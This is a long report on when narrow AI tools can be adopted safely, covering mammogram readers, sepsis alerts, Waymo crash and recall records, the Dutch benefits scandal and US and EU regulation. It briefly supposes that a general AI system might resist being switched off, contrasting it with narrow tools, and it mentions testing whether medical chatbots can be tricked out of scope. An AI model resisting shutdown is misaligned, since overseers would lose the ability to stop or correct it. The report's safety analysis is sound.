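The formula assumes a constant yearly risk, which is doubtful for a technology that changes so quickly. If better safety methods halved a 0.1% yearly risk every ten years, the total over 50 years would be about 1.9%. If systems became more powerful faster than people learned to control them, the total would be higher than the 4.9% produced by a constant risk. Either way, a safety standard that seems strict for one year may be far too loose for a system that society intends to keep.

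### The value of waiting

When a choice can't be undone, there is a case for delaying it until more is known. Keep The Future Human makes this argument about AGI. People can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still get the benefits. If they rush and get it wrong, they may have no second chance.

A simple model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a new system is worth 100 units if it is safe and people start using it now, but only 80 if they wait ten years. If it is unsafe, using it causes a permanent loss of 1,000. During the ten years, researchers find out for certain whether it is safe, and people use it only if it is. (All the numbers are invented.)

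| Chance that the system is unsafe | Average result of starting now | Average result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 79 |
| 2% | 78 | 78 |
| 10% | −10 | 72 |

Waiting is better if the chance of disaster is above about 2%. Most of the value of waiting comes from the fact that the loss is permanent. If people could repair the damage for 100 units instead of losing 1,000, starting now would be better even with a 10% chance of failure, because it would be worth 80 units and waiting would be worth 72.

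A pause also has to include safety research, or it mostly just delays the risk. If researchers knew no more after ten years than at the start, and people went ahead anyway, the average result at 10% would be −28, which is worse than starting immediately.

The strongest reason against waiting is that the harm from delay can be irreversible too. If delaying AI delays a cure by five years, the deaths from that disease in those years can't be undone. Keep The Future Human admits that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". Its claim that almost everyone would still benefit leaves out the people who die during the wait.

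The harm done by a delay depends on how much AI would help. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If a general system could prevent 1% of those deaths, 6 million people it could have saved would die during a ten-year delay. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the system could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would lose 300 million lives, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 3.75 points.

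People should therefore want to wait if they expect modest medical gains and a serious risk of extinction, but not if they expect the end of most disease and hardly any risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also leaves out cures that researchers could find with narrow tools in the meantime, which would reduce the harm done by the delay.

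For narrow tools, the choice between starting and waiting is much less stark. A health service can use a mammogram reader for some women while others get the usual two readings, as the Swedish researchers did, and stop if the results are bad. Some women benefit at once, and the service learns from real use while it still has enough radiologists to return to the old method. A trial of a highly capable general system would offer the same protection only if people could be sure they were able to end it.

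## Which sectors can adopt narrow AI safely?

Almost every sector has some uses for which narrow AI is safe enough and others for which it isn't. One hospital might use AI tools to fill cancelled appointments, mark suspicious spots on mammograms and adjust sedatives overnight. A scheduling mistake wastes half an hour, but a wrong dose could kill a patient. It therefore makes more sense to judge each use, including the people, limits and procedures around the tool, than a whole sector such as medicine or finance.

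### Six tests

The failures in medicine and finance suggest six tests for any proposed use, though no regulator has adopted these tests as a standard.

1. There is an agreed correct answer. Somebody can find out without the tool's help whether an output was right.
2. Feedback arrives in time. People learn the correct answers before many more errors have built up.
3. The tool has limited authority. A person, or a fixed limit that the tool can't change, stands between its output and the harm.
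4. Errors are recoverable. People can reverse a wrong decision and repair most of its effects.
5. Failures stay local. A fault doesn't strike every site at once or set off failures elsewhere.
6. There is a working fallback. Staff could carry on without the tool today, and have practised doing so.

Strength on one test can make up for weakness on another, so the number of passes isn't a score. For example, a tool that misses a cancer may cause permanent harm, but a radiologist also looks at the image. The worst combination is a tool that can cause permanent harm and acts without any check. Such a tool needs strong evidence that it does better than the people it replaces. Driverless taxis are the clearest example of a tool with that evidence.

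| Use | Main weaknesses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader working with a radiologist | Feedback takes up to two years, and some errors are permanent | Safe while enough radiologists remain |
| Sepsis alert | Accuracy varies by hospital, and treatment hides the correct answer | Safe after a silent trial on site |
| Card fraud filter | Thieves change their methods | Safe if customers can quickly release a payment |
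| Credit score | No correct answer for refused applicants | Safe only with checks on refusals |
| Trading program | Errors multiply and spread within seconds | Safe only behind automatic limits |
| Driverless taxi on city streets | Acts alone, can kill, and shares its software with the whole fleet | Safe for one company in the cities measured |
| Driverless taxi on freeways | The same, with no published crash record | Not yet |
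| Aircraft maintenance forecasts | Serious faults are rare, so feedback is thin | Safe alongside scheduled inspections |
| Learned flight controls | One error can kill everybody on board | Not yet |
| Electricity demand forecasts | One bad forecast affects a whole region | Safe with reserve power |
| Automatic control of a power grid | Failures spread faster than people can react | Only behind conventional protection |
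| Police face matching | A false match can lead to an arrest | Only as a lead to investigate |
| Risk scores for crime or welfare fraud | Nearly all six tests | Unsafe |

### Hospitals and banks

Clinics can safely adopt AI programs that read mammograms if they use them as the Swedish trial did, with a radiologist reading every image the program processes. A clinic that let the program clear women by itself would be using it differently and would need a separate trial. If a clinic lets its spare radiologists go, it also becomes less able over time to fall back on human readers.

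The first test is harder for sepsis alerts to pass. Epic's first model did so much better in some hospitals than in others that good results elsewhere are not enough to justify switching an alert on. But the alert has little authority, since a nurse or doctor decides what to do, and staff already know how to work without it. A hospital takes only a small risk if it runs the alert silently for a few months, counts its hits and misses, and then decides whether to use it.

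Fraud filters do well on nearly every test because customers supply the correct answers. Credit scores lack this advantage, but a lender can get some of the missing answers by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With a sample of 1,000, the lender could estimate their default rate to within about 3 percentage points. If 40% of them defaulted, at a loss of $5,000 each, and the rest earned the lender $800 each, the sample would cost about $1.5 million. That is a lot for a small lender, but a large one could afford it, and a regulator could reasonably expect large lenders to do it.

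A trading program is acceptable if an automatic limit stops it when its position gets too big. Knight Capital had failed to connect a limit of this kind. Market-wide halts are still necessary because a limit inside one firm doesn't stop many firms from making the same mistake at once.

Simple models are common in decisions about individuals. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of machine learning they collected that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques and a small set of hand-picked inputs. They see safety as a major reason, because complicated models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. A short list of inputs also makes it easier to spot one that shouldn't be there, though someone still has to object to its use.

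### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better candidate for adoption than they look, because a large fleet can build up a measured safety record. Crashes are easy to recognise, and the company usually hears about them quickly. A tool needs such a record when it acts without anyone's approval and its mistakes can kill.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes such a record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these rates for city streets:

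| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, about 3 of them serious, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, with 58 serious. The counts include every injury crash in which a Waymo car made contact while driving, whoever was at fault and whoever was hurt.

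Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Finally, it raises the injury figure because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Waymo counts its own crashes per vehicle, so the human rate has to count crashed vehicles too. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles.

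*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the benchmark matches the places and conditions of the driving. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix mostly because the human benchmarks differ.

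Waymo's exact safety advantage is uncertain, but it remains under deliberately harsh assumptions. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. If the human rate everywhere were also as low as in Phoenix, Waymo would still have about half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

An independent study also supports Waymo's figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to police. The 68% figure compares 64 Waymo crashes with about 200 expected from human drivers.

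IIHS found a much smaller advantage in San Francisco, where the rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than for human drivers, and none in Austin, where it was 4% higher. The Austin result means very little because, according to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers had data on only about 555,000 miles there, over which human drivers would have had roughly two crashes. The San Francisco result includes minor crashes, which Waymo's headline figures leave out, so the cars may be better at preventing injuries than at avoiding minor crashes.

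Many of the cars are also empty, so fewer people can get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was on board in 52% of driverless crashes. At least one person was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes it compared, 44% of the driverless crashes with passengers in the car, and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven crashes. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anybody is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. This seems a good answer for the overall result, but empty cars still lower the injury figures.

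Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang found no sign, in how the cars were moving at impact, that the driverless cars had caused these crashes by braking abruptly.

Other companies' self-driving cars could be much safer or much less safe than Waymo's. US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS says only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. There also hasn't been enough driving to judge the rate of fatal crashes. Even if a fleet had no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, its true rate could be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles (the 95% upper bound, 3/n), which is roughly the US average.

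### Recalls of driverless cars

Many dangerous mistakes never cause a crash, so they don't appear in these figures. Some have led to recalls, which for Waymo are usually software updates.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to CarScoops, and Waymo said it had updated all of them by November 2025. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents happened after the update.

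Waymo's freeway driving followed a similar pattern. In the spring of 2026, several of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. The company restricted freeway trips and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were blocking the road.

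On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) says the state called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that earlier corrective action hadn't prevented the latest incidents. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Nobody had been hurt. At the end of November the company still had no final fix.

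A second recall, filed the same day, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which something briefly blocked an officer from view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall, and no regulator could retrain 4,488 human drivers that quickly.

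Because the cars share software, a fault can affect all of them at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, partly because so many of them sent help requests to remote staff at the same time. Stopping is a good fallback when one car has a problem, but hundreds of stopped cars can block streets that fire engines need. Twenty thousand driverless cars would make this problem bigger without changing the crash rate per mile.

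A city can reasonably allow Waymo's cars on ordinary streets like those where they already have a record. Driving on freeways and driving in snow are separate uses, because neither Waymo's figures nor the IIHS study covers freeways, and the cities in the data get hardly any snow. Regulators should also require every operator to publish its mileage. IIHS says current federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

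Narayanan and Kapoor note that driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast each round of road testing could grow. The slow expansion also produced evidence of how the cars' crash rate compared with that of human drivers. A company that put 100,000 cars on the road in its first year might have caused many crashes before anyone could make that comparison.

### Aircraft and power grids

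An airline can safely use AI to predict which parts are wearing out. A mechanic inspects each flagged part to see whether the warning was right, and if the tool misses a fault, the scheduled inspection should still find it. This use would no longer be safe if the airline came to trust the tool so much that it lengthened the time between inspections.

AI flight controls are much harder to approve. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n bound, showing this from experience alone would require about three billion hours without such a failure. The world's airliners fly well under 100 million hours a year, so that would take more than 30 years. Engineers instead have to show from the design that the system won't fail, which is difficult when its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules they can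 read.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a warning about giving narrow systems too much authority, although the software followed fixed rules and wasn't AI. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. MCAS could do this repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor readings were wrong and the pilots had no fallback they could use in time to regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

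Electricity companies can use narrow AI fairly safely to forecast demand. They learn the correct answer within hours, and they keep spare generating capacity because every forecast is somewhat wrong. A model that opened and closed lines would be riskier, since an overloaded line shifts its load onto neighbouring lines. In August 2003 a power failure that began in Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario and cut off about 50 million people. An ordinary software fault had disabled the control room's alarms nearly two hours earlier, and for much of that time the operators didn't know it. AI could sensibly advise grid operators, but it shouldn't be able to override the conventional relays that disconnect equipment at fixed limits.

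### Police and welfare

Police use narrow AI to match faces and to predict crime, and the two uses do very differently on the tests. Face matching has a correct answer, because the person in the photograph either is or isn't the suspect. The main danger is what officers do with a match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's camera. A 2024 settlement left the software unchanged, but the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone.

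Crime prediction doesn't have a correct answer of this kind. The data come from recorded crimes and arrests, which depend partly on where police were looking. If police send more patrols to a district because of a model's prediction, they will record more crimes there, and the prediction will seem correct. Relins and Birks argue that evidence about narrow tools carries over from one place to another when the task is the same. Experience with sepsis alerts suggests this is too optimistic even in medicine, and police records vary at least as much as hospital records.

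The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is probably the best-documented failure of a narrow risk score. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they had scored so high.

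The tax authority often stopped a family's payments during an investigation, and it could demand back everything the family had received over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The wider scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. That December, the country's data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

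The model did badly on five of the six tests:

- Its correct answers were officials' own past judgements, which treated a clerical mistake much like fraud.
- Feedback took years. Families appealed, but the highest administrative court backed the harsh repayment rule until October 2019.
- An official had to approve each decision, but couldn't challenge a score that came without reasons.
- Compensation couldn't give families back their homes or the years they had spent in debt.
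- One model scored applications for the whole country, so there was no local office whose different results might have raised questions.

Only the fallback was easy, because staff could have chosen applications to check at random. A random sample would also have shown how often ordinary families made mistakes, which the authority needed to know to judge the model.

The software was only partly to blame for the scandal. Human investigators targeted some families without it, and the repayment rule would have ruined people who had made small mistakes even if every score had been accurate. This is the best argument for judging the whole use of a tool, including the people and rules around it. The same agency could use a similar model to find families who haven't claimed a benefit they are entitled to, and an error would then result in an unnecessary letter.

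### Narrow systems that could do catastrophic harm

The tests so far cover tools that fail, but some narrow tools could do the most damage when they work as designed.

Biological design models learn from proteins or genetic sequences and propose new ones, which helps researchers develop medicines and vaccines. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to create a biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities. It predicts that the first society-wide AI risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the rest. The article is an opinion piece, and some of its examples, such as GPT-4o's flattery of its users, come from general-purpose models, but its central point seems right. It is much less certain how much these models would help an attacker, who would also need materials,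 equipment and practical skill to turn a design into a weapon.

A biological design model could pass all six tests. Scientists can check its proposals in a laboratory, nothing happens until a person acts on them, and research can go on without it. But the tests cover harm from a tool's mistakes, not harm from people who misuse its correct results. For dangerous subjects, a regulator therefore also has to consider who can get hold of the tool and what they could do with it.

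Few developers of biological AI tools seem to have asked whether their tools can be used safely. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Developers can limit access to the most capable models or leave hazardous data out of training, but neither helps much once a capable model is freely available. Governments can also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Screening is probably more reliable, because it works whichever model someone used, and even if they used none.

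Automated targeting can harm people both by design and by mistake. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that about 10% of the marks were known to be wrong and that some officers spent around 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for analysts. If the officers were right, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. These errors could kill, so a 10% error rate is harder to accept here than it might be in a tool that suggests whom to investigate, and a 20-second check does little to limit the system's influence over who is targeted.

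Nuclear early warning has the same base-rate problem as screening for a rare disease, in an extreme form. Suppose, for illustration, the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would raise that to one in 11. No one could measure how often a real system would miss an attack, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to test it on.

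In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov could use knowledge that the warning system didn't have. A more accurate AI system might have prevented this alarm, but it might also have made later officers less willing to doubt its warnings. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

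None of these systems could resist being switched off, so keeping AI narrow removes most of the danger of losing control of it. It does much less to reduce the risk of misuse, or of errors where a single wrong output can cause serious harm. The Soviet officers could have switched off their satellite system at any time, but doing so after a retaliatory launch would not have helped.

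## What practices keep a narrow tool narrow?

An organisation keeps an AI tool narrow by writing down the tool's job, testing the tool for that job on local data, limiting what it can do, and testing it again whenever the software or its use changes. US bank regulators recommend most of this but don't enforce it, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest. Human review and single-purpose design are common safeguards, but both are weaker than they look. People who check an AI tool's advice often accept it when it is wrong, and a product that does one job can start behaving differently when a supplier updates the general-purpose model inside it.

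### From purchase to retirement

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a sepsis alert. Before signing the contract, it writes a page on the intended use. The tool will estimate the risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours for adults on general wards, and a nurse who sees an alert will decide whether to call a doctor. The page also lists excluded uses, such as assessing children, assessing patients in intensive care, or deciding who gets the last free bed. These exclusions matter because a bed manager will eventually notice that the score seems to rank patients by how ill they are.

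The hospital then runs the tool on last year's records to set its own alert threshold, since the right threshold varied widely between the hospitals that tested Epic's model. It also checks whether the tool misses more cases in some groups of patients than in others.

Old records are tidier than live ones, in which blood results arrive late and some fields are empty. So the next step is a silent trial, in which the tool scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. If 50 patients a month develop sepsis, a two-month trial would include 100 cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. A small hospital with five cases a month would need 20 months to reach the same precision, so it would do better to pool its results with similar hospitals.

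Once the alert is in use, software should enforce the tool's limits, so that it can read vital signs and laboratory results and display an alert but can't order antibiotics or edit the record. A written policy alone is not enough. Knight Capital had set a position limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the controls that could have blocked its orders.

The hospital also decides in advance when to stop using the tool. Otherwise, the people who championed it will be deciding whether its results are bad enough to abandon it. The hospital might switch the alert off if fewer than one alert in ten is right over a month, or if laboratory data stop arriving for an hour. It names a person on each shift who can do this without asking permission. These triggers will not catch every problem, because slow declines take much longer to detect than sudden faults.

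Staff repeat the earlier steps on a smaller scale for each update. They test the new version on old cases, run it alongside the current one with its output hidden, and keep the current one ready to restore. A second person checks the installation, which would have saved Knight. Every few months, one ward works a shift without the alert to keep up the nurses' skill at spotting sepsis and to find out what else has come to depend on the score.

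That last question comes up again when the tool is retired. A dashboard, a bed list and a research database may all be using the score by then, and staff have to disconnect each of them and keep the logs in case a patient later asks about a decision. They also have to remove the code, since Knight's losses came from retired code that nobody had removed.

None of these steps is technically difficult, but they all take staff time, and many hospitals skip even the local accuracy test.

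### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

Under ordinary FDA rules, a manufacturer needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for a hip implant than for software that its developer wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future updates when the device first goes through review. If an update follows the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

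A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a mammogram reader, the description might say that the company will retrain the program on images from two more makes of scanner. The protocol might require the new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 88% and a specificity of at least 95% on 2,000 new scans, and to do no more than two points worse than before in any age group. (These figures are invented.) The company wouldn't release a version that failed any of these requirements. It couldn't use the plan to add lung cancer, or to let the program clear women without a radiologist, because those changes would alter the intended use.

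Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, recalls describing such plans as test-driven development in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved". That is a fair description, and it means that a plan is only as good as its tests. Suppose a retrained version is slightly below the standard but has a 20% chance of passing through luck. A company that tries five such versions has a 67% chance that at least one passes:

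1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to be one point worse than the previous version, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule. A good protocol therefore compares every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed, and uses fresh test data each time.

Even with the plan, the hospital needs to run its own checks, because an update can meet a national standard and still do worse with one hospital's patients. The hospital therefore needs to be told about each update before it arrives.

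### SR 26-2, the guidance for US banks

In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a fairly complex method that uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. This includes credit scores but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Knight's order router would probably not have counted as a model, although it lost a large amount of money in 45 minutes.

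The guidance describes several practices that help to keep a model within its purpose:

- Effective challenge means that objective experts examine a model throughout its life. They need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to be honest and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.
- Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a model predicted that 5% of a group of borrowers would default and 8% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
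- A bank that extends a model beyond its original use should consider analysing the new use and reviewing whether its existing controls are enough. It might have built a score for car loans, for instance, and now want to set credit card limits with it.

Of these, giving challengers enough standing is probably the hardest. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw in a model that earns the bank a lot of money may be unable to do anything about it. Outcomes analysis is also incomplete, because it can't cover refused applicants.

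SR 26-2 also covers models that banks buy. The supplier may keep the code and data secret, but under the guidance the bank should still understand how the model works, have it validated and compare its results with actual outcomes. Validation normally comes before first use. If a bank needs the model sooner, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

All of this is advice. SR 26-2 says that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism, though regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some autonomy) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance omits the models that are hardest to test.

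The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Another in the same publication, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to govern these tools under their existing duties. Both are right, because SR 26-2 tells banks to let their general risk management decide the controls for anything it doesn't cover, but doesn't help them decide how to test a chatbot.

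The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) that regulators would ask the industry "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and it seems not to have appeared by early December.

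In the meantime, the OCC has given its examiners a framework, mainly for generative and agentic AI. The document calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers ordinary AI products as well as more advanced ones. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives the AI and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments could therefore be a bigger risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

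Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may record before it deploys such a system: what the system is and isn't for, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The list resembles the hospital's page on its sepsis alert but covers actions in more detail. The law firm notes that the framework creates no requirements for banks either.

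Examiners' questions may still have some effect, because a bank that expects an examiner to ask for a list of its AI systems will probably keep one. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes similar questions and risk tiers for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. Federal regulators are also rewriting their guidance on suppliers, which is again non-binding. Comments are due by 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

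### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper doesn't set policy and isn't draft guidance. It also doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

The paper places each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving neutral information, to directing somebody to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Among the paper's examples given by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising a person with chest pain on whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the device only provides words. Prescribing antibiotics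 without supervision for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment without supervision for a stroke.

Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't move a product down the scale if its advice still pushed the patient towards a decision. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. Both details would make it harder for a company to get lighter regulation by choosing its words carefully.

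To test such devices, the FDA borrows from how the medical profession assesses doctors, because nobody can test a chatbot on every possible question, just as nobody can test a doctor on every possible patient. The manufacturer would first run the finished product, not just the model inside it, through benchmarks covering up to ten kinds of ability. One is staying in scope when users try to trick or coax the device into leaving it, though a device that refuses too much would also fail. Others include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and giving the same answer when a question is reworded.

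The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from old patient data, through silent trials and trained actors posing as patients, to clinicians' judgements of real cases and full prospective studies. This second stage is essential because, in the UK experiment with chatbots, models that did well on exam-style questions did badly when members of the public had to describe their own symptoms. Trained actors are presumably a better substitute than the simulated patients in that experiment, but an actor who has learned a script may still mention symptoms that a worried person would leave out.

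Under the paper's proposal, a language model could grade a device's answers if it is independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the device's underlying model. Independence alone is not enough, since Feng and colleagues found that AI judges ranked medical answers differently than physicians did.

After launch, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations and watch for drift. For the underlying models, the FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a developer would describe its model's architecture, training data and known medical failures, and commit to announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. The paper acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, so the file may contain little unless device makers refuse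 to buy models without one.

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Several of these disagreements matter for keeping devices within their tested use.

The largest question is when the testing should happen. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version on one group of patients, can bankrupt a small company, and misses failures that only appear in use. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has said similar things about other devices but has been reluctant to make the trade in practice, and that the monitoring may require new legal powers.

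Trading early testing for later monitoring makes sense only where mistakes show up quickly. If a device drafts letters that a doctor reads the same afternoon, monitoring will soon find most of its faults. If a device reassures people about symptoms, its worst mistakes may take months or years to appear, and some patients will never link a late diagnosis to a chatbot. Innolitics has clients who would save money on early testing, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

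Commenters also disagree about who should be responsible for a bad result. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their tools. This is convincing for the model itself, since few clinics could test one. But only the hospital can see how its staff use the product and what happens to its patients, so it can't hand over all the responsibility.

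The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and exclude software that isn't legally a medical device. It warns that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products. Lenz makes the more basic objection that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for tests device makers already do, and that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how a company should specify what a device with varied outputs is supposed to produce. Without that specification, nobody can say what counts as a pass. Relins and Birks raised the same difficulty about police reports.

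*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in early November the FDA was still only planning to develop a policy.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law. It regulates high-risk uses and general-purpose models separately, so a product can fall under both sets of rules.

Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on what a system is for. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, hiring and sorting emergency patients, but the rule on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. AI that is a regulated product of certain kinds, or a safety component of one, also counts as high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The provider has to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation using it has to follow the instructions,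 monitor it and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. A system on the list can be exempt from these duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories, but not if it profiles people.

The rules for general-purpose models apply however the model is eventually used. Developers must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties, including evaluating safety and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

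In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which it had meant to apply from August of that year. The dates are now:

| From | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
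| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses on the list, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

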